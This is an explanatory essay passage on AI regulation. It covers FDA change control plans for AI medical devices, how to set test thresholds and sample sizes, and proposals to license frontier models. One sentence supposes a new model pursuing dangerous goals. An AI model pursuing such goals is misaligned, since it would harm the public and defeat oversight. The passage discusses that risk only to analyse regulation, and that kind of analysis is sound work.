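Regulators usually issue permits on the assumption that a product will stay fairly stable, but AI companies often update their models. American medical-device law partly addresses this problem. Since December 2022, a manufacturer has been able to ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes in it without a new application.

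Under the agency's guidance for AI devices, a manufacturer's plan should describe each intended change, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release it, and assess its benefits and risks. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. A company could plan to retrain a system that finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, but it could not use the plan to make the system look for cancer.

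The test has to be demanding enough to replace a regulator's review. Suppose the lung system finds 92% of cases, and the plan lets each new version be two percentage points worse than the last. After five updates, the system could find only 82% of cases without violating the plan. It is safer to measure every version against a fixed minimum, such as 90%.

The number of test cases matters too. If a new version truly finds only 88% of collapsed lungs, it has more than a 20% chance of finding 90% or more in a test with 200 cases. With 2,000 cases, the chance falls to about 0.3%. The plan should also limit repeated attempts. A company that tested five such versions on 200 fresh cases each would have about a 70% chance that at least one passed.

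The EU has a similar arrangement. Article 13 requires the instructions to list any changes the provider determined in advance at the first assessment. Both approaches resemble nuclear change control, except that a nuclear licensee judges each change when it arises, while a device maker must describe the change and the test beforehand.

This would suit routine updates to a frontier model's safeguards. A provider could agree with the regulator in advance that it may replace its weapons classifier with a retrained one that blocks at least 99% of a secret set of harmful requests. Writing a plan for a more capable model would be much harder, because the provider may not know what the model can do until it has trained it. The plan would have to end at that point, and the provider would have to go back to the regulator.

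### Proposals to license frontier models

Some people want governments to license the most capable models as they license reactors. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body whose licences would depend on companies maintaining risk management, testing before deployment, control over their data and incident reporting.

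A September 2025 bill from the same two senators would instead require developers of advanced systems to take part in a US Department of Energy testing programme before deployment, with a penalty of at least $1 million for each day of violation. Eleven months of non-compliance would cost at least $330 million, which is more likely to influence a large company than a single penalty under SB 53.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) discusses licensing as one way to enforce safety standards. Licensing's main attraction is that a company must make its safety case before the model can do harm, whereas under SB 53 the attorney general acts after a company has broken its framework. A licence could also specify the safeguards, how the model may be accessed and how many agents may work together. It could cover internal use, where some of the worst incidents of 2026 began. Because competitors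 would face the same conditions, a company would lose less business by complying.

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha et al., 2023) questions whether licensing would work. A licensing agency has to know what makes a model safe, and governments have few people who can judge this. Licences can also protect established companies from new competitors that can't afford the process. Suspicion is reasonable when a market leader asks for licences, but its motives don't show whether they would make anyone safer.

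The shortage of expertise is the more serious objection. Engineers could calculate how Millstone's heat exchangers would behave in warmer water, but nobody can calculate whether a new model will pursue dangerous goals. An agency could respond by approving whatever the company submits, which would give the public false confidence, or by refusing nearly everything, which would keep useful models from people who need them. It could more reliably judge conditions it can inspect, such as whether a test environment is connected to the internet.

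Slow approval is another difficulty. Raising the limit at Millstone took eleven months from application to approval, and an AI company can release several models in that time. If the agency and the company agreed on some types of changes in advance, many routine updates could be made much faster, and the agency's staff would be free to work on models with new abilities.

Licensing also has limited reach. A US agency could stop an American company from selling an unlicensed model, but it couldn't easily stop people from downloading one that a foreign developer had published. Strict conditions at home might even push some users towards models with fewer safeguards. These problems weaken the case for licensing capabilities that are already freely available. They matter less for the strongest models, which only a few companies can train and which run mostly on those companies' own servers or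 on large cloud services that a regulator can find.
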